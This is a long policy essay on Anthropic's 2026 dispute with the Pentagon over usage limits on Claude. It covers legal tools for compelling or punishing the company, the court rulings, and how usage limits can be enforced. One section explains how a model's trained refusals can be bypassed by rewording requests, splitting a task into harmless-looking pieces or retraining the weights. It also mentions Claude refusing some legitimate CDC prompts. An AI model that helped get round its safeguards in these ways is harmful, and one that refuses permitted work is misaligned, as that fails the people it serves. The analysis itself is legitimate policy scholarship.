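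Switzerland's model is among the most purely public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the code. The model, Apertus, came out in September 2025 with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token:

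6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is about one-eightieth of what xAI used for Grok 4 two months earlier, and it would cost $7 million to $13 million at the rental prices used for Grok 4. Apertus was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024. Switzerland got a very cheap model that it fully controls, but the model was more than a year behind other open-weight models.

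Abu Dhabi has spent more and got closer. K2 Horizon, from an institute at its state-founded AI university, scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, the same as the model from Reflection, a Pentagon supplier. The European Union's OpenEuroLLM project has a budget of about €37 million, less than a third of what the Chinese company MiniMax spent on research and training compute in a year. In 2025, South Korea picked five private teams, promised them chips and other support worth roughly $380 million, and planned to drop the weaker ones along the way.

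France has also backed a private company instead of building a model itself. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading European model developer. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. Mistral had agreed in February 2025 to develop military AI with Helsing, a German defence company. Mistral's best open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, scored 26 in November, well below Kimi's 46 but above K2 Horizon.

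Such an agreement protects France from a refusal by a Californian company. Because the weights of Mistral Large 4 are public, France could also keep using that model if it fell out with Mistral, though it would still need Mistral for the next one. A middle power that wants this independence must currently accept a noticeably weaker model, which may be acceptable for summarising documents but much less so for cyber operations.

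### The rival-state argument

Opponents of refusal often say that it would simply hand an advantage to China. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A refusal by American companies slows only the United States and its allies.
2. China's military keeps getting better models.
3. The American lead in military AI therefore shrinks or disappears.
4. The United States is more restrained than its rivals in how it uses military power.

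Therefore a refusal makes the world more dangerous, including by the standards of the people who refused.

The first premise is mostly right. The PLA doesn't buy from Anthropic, so it loses nothing when Anthropic refuses. Allied forces that rely on American suppliers could lose a lot, unless they have an arrangement like France's agreement with Mistral.

The procurement notices support the second premise. Axios also reported in August that Chinese companies were pressing ahead with models for cyber tasks while some American companies slowed releases over security risks. According to the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues more generally that the incentives to build competing models are too strong for a few "responsible stewards" to stay in control, and that the best defence against AI is more AI.

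The third premise depends heavily on how many companies refuse. If one refuses, its American competitors take over and the US keeps most of its lead. If all of them refused completely, the US military would eventually have to rely on something like Ergo. By Raschka's figures, the US would go from about three months ahead of Kimi to about three months behind it. A complete refusal would do the most to slow the US military, but it would also make the rival-state argument strongest, and people who want companies to refuse together can't easily have one effect without the other.

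A lead in models is not the same as a lead in the field, however. A military also has to approve and install the model:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If the best American model is three months ahead of the best Chinese one and both militaries take seven months to adopt a new model, the US military has a three-month lead in the field. If the PLA needed only four months, that lead would disappear even if no company refused to supply the Pentagon. No outsider has measured how quickly the PLA adopts models, but CSET's finding about short purchasing deadlines is a reason for concern. The Pentagon might gain more from faster approvals than it lost when Anthropic refused.

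### Replies to the rival-state argument

One reply is that China's progress depends partly on America's, because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. McFaul and Bresnick note reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers did this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. That is plausible, since American companies try to stop their public models from helping with exploits, which leaves less to copy. But Chinese companies copy the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to everyone, so if Anthropic refuses the Pentagon and keeps selling Claude to the public, it slows the US military without making distillation any harder. The reply works better as an argument for slowing AI development in general.

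Rivals may also respond to what they fear the United States could do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Xiao's 2025 finding about how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Although AlphaGo was not a weapon and DeepMind had not built it for the Pentagon, the researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power, and viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of the state's.

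This is evidence that American progress can spur the PLA on, which weakens the claim that China would do the same whatever American companies did. But a refusal would not necessarily calm anyone. If Chinese planners count Claude as American power whether or not the Pentagon has a contract for it, they have little reason to relax when Anthropic turns down a contract. Patell and Guest also point out that a promise of restraint is hard to believe when the people and motives behind it can change. Google's ban on weapons, for example, lasted less than seven years. Beijing probably learned more about American intentions from the Pentagon's response to Anthropic than from Anthropic's refusal.

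Another reply is that a refusal would delay the United States, but the country has time to spare. This was easier to argue in May, when CAISI measured a lead of about eight months, than in December, when Raschka put it at three. The two used different tests, so the lead may not have shrunk that much. In cyber operations, where a delay would hurt most, the measured lead is six or seven months. That would be longer than the delay caused by one company refusing if it had a close competitor, but a joint refusal could use up most of the lead.

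The fourth premise is partly a judgement about governments, and people who distrust the Pentagon will reject it. Even those who accept it have a reason to want limits, because the argument supports protecting the US lead only as long as the United States stays more restrained than its rivals. If it has to drop its limits to keep up with them, there is less reason to protect its lead.

Refusing only a few uses avoids much of the dilemma. Of the two uses Anthropic ruled out, mass surveillance of Americans would do little to help the United States in a war with China. Fully autonomous weapons could matter in such a war, but an attack drone doesn't need a frontier model. So Anthropic's limits seem to have weakened the United States little against the PLA so far. They could weaken it more if a frontier model became the best way to direct hundreds of armed drones at once. The PLA has already requested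 DeepSeek for that job in at least one notice.

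## Whether a government can overrule a refusal

Anthropic was free to turn the Pentagon down, but the US government has ways to respond to a refusal. Some could get the military a model that its maker doesn't want to supply. Others only punish the company. Punishment may change the company's mind or frighten its competitors, but the military needs a substitute in the meantime. In 2026 the government threatened to compel Anthropic and then chose to punish it.

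| Instrument | Could it get the military a model? | Use against Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, probably an existing one | Threatened in February |
| Seizure | Yes, a copy | None |
| Pentagon supply-chain law (10 USC 3252) | No | A court struck it down in August |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | No | A court upheld it in September |
| Export controls | No | Imposed in June, for a different stated reason |

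### Compulsory orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make a company accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it before other orders. The Pentagon gives this priority to roughly 300,000 orders a year, most of them routine. A maker of aircraft parts, for example, may have to serve the air force before an airline. The government pays for the goods, and the airline can't sue over the delay. A company that deliberately disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison. A court order to comply would probably worry a large company more, because judges can keep raising the fines if the company ignores it.

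The act would clearly have applied if the Pentagon had wanted the same Claude on the same terms, only sooner. But Hegseth wanted Claude without Anthropic's two limits on its use, and lawyers disagree about whether the act could compel Anthropic to supply that. The government's best argument relies on a clause that lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. On a broad reading, those conditions could include the terms of a software licence. But the regulations under the act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users had always included both limits. The executive branch wrote those regulations, however, and could change them.

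Deleting the limits from the contract might not be enough, because some of a model's limits come from its training. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, and some of its protections are also in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. If the model declined a task, the Pentagon would need Anthropic to train a different one. The regulations also allow a supplier to reject an order for something it doesn't supply.

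The closest precedent for a made-to-order product is Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The government used the act to obtain it from chemical companies, and the military specified the formula. In 2020 President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never made but was already preparing to make. These cases suggest that the government can sometimes order a variation on a company's product. But nobody can write an exact formula for retraining a frontier model, so the engineers have to experiment, and an official would find it hard to tell whether they were trying their best.

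Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to write software, or to train a model to give different answers, would violate its right to free speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when a judge ordered it to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

The Defense Production Act had been used on AI companies before, but only to make them report information about their largest training runs. President Biden did this in a 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025. Hegseth isn't known to have carried out his threat to go further. He may not have needed to, because the Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude and other companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

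### Taking a model without permission

The president has no general power to seize a company's property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to do so because Congress had not given him any. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

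A 1948 conscription law still gives the president a narrower power to take over a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Lawyers would have to argue about whether a file of model weights is an article, and whether a version of a commercial product counts as exclusively military. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars for a whole frontier company but might be close to an ordinary licence fee for one copy of a model.

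The easiest way for the government to take a model is to keep using a copy that is already installed. If Anthropic's contract ended and the Pentagon went on running Claude, Anthropic could not switch it off. It could sue, but a company whose copyrights or patents the government uses without permission can generally win only money, not a court order to stop. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. In his order of February 27, Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out, which suggests how the government might have reacted if the company had tried to cut the military off early.

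### Two laws written with saboteurs in mind

The government punished Anthropic mainly by designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The older one, 10 USC 3252, dates from 2011. Lawfare traces it to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. The law allows the secretary of defense to exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive computer systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first conclude in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available.

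This power is narrower than the public announcement suggested. Hegseth declared on February 27 that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the government conceded in court that no law supported this. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, the government also conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It further conceded that, under this designation, they could use Claude as a tool for writing software for a sensitive military system, as long as Anthropic wasn't formally a subcontractor.

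The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of information technology. Under the Act, a company normally gets 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, though an agency can act first if it finds the matter urgent. The company then has 60 days to challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

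Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, found that the older law had never been publicly used before, and the newer one only once, in a 2025 case concerning Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. That case applied only to contracts with intelligence agencies. Both laws were a strange choice for ending a contract dispute, since the Pentagon can stop buying from a supplier without either. Using them added a public accusation and pressure on other contractors to drop Claude. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defence official had told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

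### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation made under the older law. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, and the government then had to show that it would have imposed the same punishment without that speech.

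Lin relied on the government's own words to identify its motive. In the memorandum recommending the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

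Lin also ruled that the law didn't cover Anthropic's conduct, because it was about covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly argued over a contract. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. The procedure was also faulty. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and Lin held that this denied the company due process.

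Lin's free-speech ruling protects companies that criticise the government. It gives less protection to a company that refuses quietly and is then punished, although that company could still argue that it was not a saboteur. Lin also said that the Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it liked.

On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Defense News quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

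Katsas's concern is more plausible than the one the government abandoned. Anthropic can't disable Claude on a military network, but a model could refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, which should catch most refusals, but no test can cover every situation in a war. However, other companies also train their models to refuse some tasks, and the Pentagon has not designated them, which weakens the argument.

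The older law refers to an "adversary", while the 2018 act refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. An American company in a contract dispute fits the second description more easily. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it meant. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent also relied on the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and she presumably thought that Anthropic fell outside it.

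The courts also differed in how far they deferred to the Pentagon. Lin examined whether the Pentagon's reasons were genuine. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, questioned whether a court could second-guess the secretary at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

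Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors supply for them, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties. Both results could still change. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed against Lin's earlier, temporary order, but both sides agreed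 to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Export controls

Export controls gave the government a faster way to disrupt Anthropic's business. The Commerce Department's June 12 order covered only foreign nationals (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). But Anthropic couldn't easily check every user's nationality, so Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks.

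Export control law gives the Commerce Department a lot of freedom. It can require a licence by writing to a single company, as it did in 2022 when it stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Congress also exempted these decisions from the ordinary law on unreasonable agency action, one of the laws Anthropic relied on in California. A company can still bring a constitutional claim. It might also argue that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet isn't an export, since the department had long treated online access to software differently from handing over the software. Anthropic complied with the order without testing that argument in court.

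The government cited a security concern as its reason for the order, and no public evidence links the order to the dispute with the Pentagon. But it showed all frontier companies that the government could take their best products off the market overnight. An export control can't make a company supply anything, though, and this one also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

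Anthropic's direct loss was small, because its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The designations threatened much more, because many ordinary customers also work for the military. Before Lin's temporary order of March 26, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

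If all the measures took full effect, Anthropic expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. The table shows the total loss as $2 billion to $5 billion, which is an assumption about what "multiple billions" means. It compares that loss with the $18 billion that Anthropic had projected for 2026, and with the annualised revenue of $30 billion (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) that it announced in early April.

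| Loss | Share of $18 billion | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, at most $0.1 billion a year | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Feared wider loss, $2–5 billion | 11–28% | 7–17% |

Losing a quarter of its revenue would be very serious for most companies, but Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, a period that included the blacklisting. At that pace, three weeks of growth would make up for even the $5 billion loss.

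The growth doesn't prove that the punishment was harmless. Lin's temporary order suspended most of it within a month, and Anthropic might have grown even faster without it. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate of its losses, while the government cited the company's growth to argue that they were small. The actual loss was probably well below the estimate, because the broadest measures lasted only four weeks. Anthropic could therefore afford to keep refusing, as the fourth premise requires. A company that was growing more slowly, or that sold mostly to defence contractors, might have had to give in.

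### What compulsion cannot get

A compulsory order binds the company, but its employees can still resign. The Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude would make it very hard for the government to keep them at work, and some of the researchers most likely to leave could get a job at any competitor. The government would still have the existing model, but it might lose some of the people who could build the next one.

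A seized model also loses its value quickly. While other companies are willing to sell, its useful life is roughly:

useful life = lead over the best model still for sale

If Claude were two months ahead of ChatGPT and both kept improving at the same rate, a seized copy of Claude would be the better model for only two months. After that, the Pentagon would do better to buy ChatGPT. The copy would stay useful for longer if every American company refused, but even then a usable open-weight model would overtake it within months. Seizure makes most sense when a model can do something no other model can and the government needs it immediately.

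Courts move slowly compared with AI, and the delay helps whichever side benefits from the rules in force until a decision. Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, so Anthropic could keep most of its customers while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide and left the other designation in place during that time. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, so even a victory would have come too late for Anthropic to keep most of that work.

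Punishing one supplier may also deter others. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Before the dispute, Bowne had concluded that AI firms prefer contracts they can negotiate flexibly with the Pentagon. They have less reason to negotiate openly if a disagreement can get them blacklisted.

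So far Anthropic's main competitors have signed up with the Pentagon instead of staying away. The damage may appear later in ways that would be hard to detect, such as a start-up never bidding or a company withholding its best model from government buyers.

### How China differs

China's government faces far weaker legal limits. Its intelligence law obliges companies to help the state, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation requires them to hand over civilian resources that the state requisitions, in return for compensation. A company would also have almost no chance of doing what Anthropic did in California, because Chinese law bars courts from hearing challenges to acts of state in national defence, and the courts answer to the Communist Party.

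The Chinese government also has ways to prevent a refusal. State-backed investors have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of technology companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received board seats in return. In 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees were not free to travel abroad. If that is right, the state has also made it harder for them to leave, an option American researchers have.

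Even so, China can't order its researchers to have good ideas. It still needs people who want the next model to succeed, and some of the best may emigrate before the government considers them important enough to keep from leaving. But the fifth premise, that a government can't or won't compel a company, is much weaker in China than in the United States.

### Should elected officials decide?

The US government's best argument is that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military fights. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress, which funds those forces and writes the laws they must obey. Nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, and people who admire the two limits he set might feel differently about limits set by another company. For example, a company with large sales in China would have the same legal right as Anthropic to forbid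 the Pentagon to use its model in defending Taiwan.

Private limits could also be dangerous, because an officer can't keep track of different rules from a dozen suppliers during an attack. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules. But if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon's objection is understandable, because a commander shouldn't have to phone a supplier during a missile attack.

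This is a strong argument against giving a supplier a say in ongoing operations, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that declines to sell. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it change suppliers. If the Pentagon can buy another model, elected officials keep control of the military whether or not Anthropic takes part. They would lose some of that control only if no substitute existed, which is when the case for compulsion is strongest.

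The argument also assumes that the law already reflects what voters want. Amodei told Michael that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A contract for all lawful purposes would allow such surveillance until Congress acted. Duffy thinks Congress should set the limits on AI in war and surveillance, rather than a company's terms of service. By the February deadline, Congress's main contribution had been a letter from four senators asking the two sides to keep talking.

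Some legal instruments would also have more democratic authority than others. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents compel companies, within limits it chose. The government instead used laws that Congress had written to keep saboteurs out of military computers. An order under the Defense Production Act would at least have raised the question of compulsion openly, and the courts could have decided how far the power went.

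## Supplying a model but forbidding some uses

Anthropic wanted to keep selling Claude to the Pentagon for all but two uses. A military that accepts such a condition is not delayed, so the condition can only work by constraining what the military does with the model. For that to happen, the military must want to do the forbidden thing and need this company's model for it, and the company must have some way to enforce the limit.

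### What Anthropic excluded and what the Pentagon demanded

Amodei (2026) set out the two exclusions on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. One was mass domestic surveillance, though Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for the whole population. Amodei argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

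The other exclusion was fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as weapons that choose and attack their targets with people "out of the loop entirely". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. The weapons limit could therefore lapse as models improved, although Amodei named no test they would have to pass. The surveillance limit would lapse only if the law changed, and perhaps not even then.

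On January 9, Hegseth had told the Pentagon to require every supplier to accept "any lawful use" of its models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon and Anthropic therefore disagreed only about lawful uses that Anthropic would not allow.

The Pentagon may not have been attempting any such use. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exclusions had not hindered the military's use of Claude. OpenAI, which was negotiating at the same time, said the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If both are right, the limits had not yet constrained anything, and their value was in restricting what the Pentagon might want to do later.

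### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Intercept sued and obtained the July 2025 agreements with all four companies and OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. When Biddle reported on them in September, the government had not yet released Google's or xAI's contracts for classified networks.

| Company | General permission | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
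|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (what it sought) | Lawful uses with two exceptions | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance, even with purchased data | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful purpose | Contract not public | Contract not public |
| xAI | All lawful purposes | Contract not public | Contract not public |

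OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than its public promise. The company says its technology will not direct any autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If the Pentagon's policy allows a weapon to choose its own targets, the published clause doesn't prohibit using OpenAI's model to direct it.

The surveillance clause was also weak at first, ruling out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, amid the backlash against the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The ban covers the example Amodei had given four days earlier, but it applies only to deliberate surveillance, so a search aimed at foreigners that also picked up Americans would probably be allowed. The Pentagon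 also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the service.

The Pentagon gave OpenAI much of the surveillance limit that it had refused to give Anthropic. It may have found the limit easier to accept as a clarification of "all lawful purposes" than as an exception. It may also have wanted to show that Anthropic was the problem. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not get the same deal.

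OpenAI also says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to those rules cannot loosen the contract's limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for one Pentagon directive, in a sentence about testing, but none for "applicable law" or "Department policy". Unless an unpublished clause settles this, the Pentagon could argue that a new policy changes what the contract allows.

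Much less is known about the other seven suppliers' terms. The Pentagon announced in May that it would put all eight suppliers' products to "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but that is a guess. One company with a Pentagon contract said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). Turner, the researcher who quit DeepMind over Google's contract, believed Google had won no binding limits.

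In the 2025 agreements, all four companies, including Anthropic, agreed to help refine frontier models for areas that included "autonomous systems". Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that this cast doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. But an autonomous system need not be a weapon, and Anthropic had openly offered to do research on autonomous weapons. It refused to let the military rely on Claude in such weapons before that research had succeeded.

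### Five ways to enforce a limit

A company that forbids a use has five main ways to enforce the ban. These give the company very different powers once the model is on a classified network.

| Method | What the company can see | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract language | Nothing | Protest or sue, if it learns of a breach |
| Training the model to decline | Nothing | Block some requests automatically |
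| Hosting the model itself | Possibly requests and answers | Filter requests and change the filters |
| Engineers on site | Whatever their work and clearance allow | Object, or stop helping |
| Ending the service | Nothing | Shut off a hosted model, or withhold updates from an installed one |

#### Contract language

Anthropic's limits were mainly contractual, and it could not read the military's prompts on classified systems. It would have learned of a breach only if someone had told it, which might have meant revealing classified information. Google's employees similarly warned in their April letter that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge because the work was classified, the Miami Herald reported.

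A contract can still influence behaviour that nobody outside is watching. Government lawyers read contracts, and an officer who is uneasy about an order can point to a written ban. This helps if the military generally intends to keep its word, but much less if officials have decided to break the contract and can classify the evidence.

#### Training the model to decline

A trained refusal goes wherever the model goes, so it works on a closed network without any monitoring. It is also easy to get around. Suppose a model declines a forbidden request 90% of the time, and each rewording has the same independent chance of being declined. A user who tries ten wordings will get at least one answer with probability:

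1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

In practice a model that declines one wording of a request is more likely to decline the next, so the true figure would be lower. But a user can also split the job into smaller requests. A request to match two lists of addresses looks harmless, and the model can't tell whether the lists came from a foreign army's payroll or an American data broker. Anyone with direct access to the weights could retrain the model to stop declining, using far less compute than the original training took.

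A model trained to be cautious will also sometimes refuse a legitimate request in the middle of an operation. Two documents that Biddle obtained indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

#### Hosting the model itself

OpenAI says it kept more control than Anthropic by providing its model only through the cloud. It runs a "safety stack" around the model, including classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses). It says this setup lets it independently verify that the Pentagon respects its limits.

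It is unclear how much a company can see of how the government uses its model. On a classified network, even the company's cleared staff presumably need the government's permission to look at users' requests. OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that may deal with this, but the government blacked out all of it. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section.

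OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need the model on board. This is a good argument about a single attack drone, but it is less convincing for a headquarters system that directs hundreds of them. A model in a data centre could assign the targets before launch, and a small vision model on each drone could then guide it to its target.

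A presidential order has since made this kind of control harder to keep. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also covers the ability to "prevent use" of a system. A filter that the Pentagon knew about and accepted from the start would probably comply, but one that OpenAI later tightened without notice might not, although OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack.

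The memorandum doesn't change existing contracts by itself. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, said officials would have to put it into effect contract by contract, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. She said she was waiting to see what that would look like in a clause.

#### Engineers on site

OpenAI's February amendment provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. OpenAI says safety researchers with security clearances will also be involved. These people could notice a forbidden use that nobody at headquarters would otherwise hear about.

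But engineers may not be free to report what they see. An engineer with a security clearance cannot pass classified details to an executive who lacks one. Engineers' main job is to help the military use the product, and a few of them cannot watch thousands of users. They have more influence over new tools, because they can decline to help build them.

The 2025 agreements gave all four companies another source of information. The Pentagon could brief them on its missions, its plans for AI and the threats it faced, and could share data for testing models. In return, the companies would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. A company could learn from the briefings how the military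 hopes to use its model, but they don't replace a record of how the military has used it.

#### Ending the service

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. To do so, it would have to learn of the breach, be confident enough to act on classified evidence, and risk the treatment Anthropic received. A company that hosts its model could in principle turn it off, but the June memorandum is meant to prevent that.

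The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This includes work as a subcontractor, so a company could not keep its limits on use and still supply the military through an integrator like Palantir. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, which Breaking Defense interprets as leaving room for the NSA to keep using Mythos.

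### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Biddle reports that 120 schoolchildren died, while Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports 175 deaths, mostly of young girls. The strike came two days after Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and US forces were still using Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike, he said he did not know.

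Claude may have had nothing to do with it. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed an outdated record in Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker wrote that people had failed to update a database, and "other people built a system fast enough to ...". Later reports suggested that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November.

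Claude may not have been the only language model involved in the campaign. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The declaration was for a lawsuit against xAI, Grok's maker, so the Pentagon may have had a reason to stress how useful Grok was.

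Even if Claude did suggest the school as a target, that would not have broken either of Anthropic's limits. Nobody was spying on Americans, and if an officer approved the target, as officers normally do in Maven, the weapon was not fully autonomous. Amodei's February statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses of Claude that Anthropic supported. With perfect monitoring, Anthropic could have answered Bloomberg's question, but it would not have found a breach of contract.

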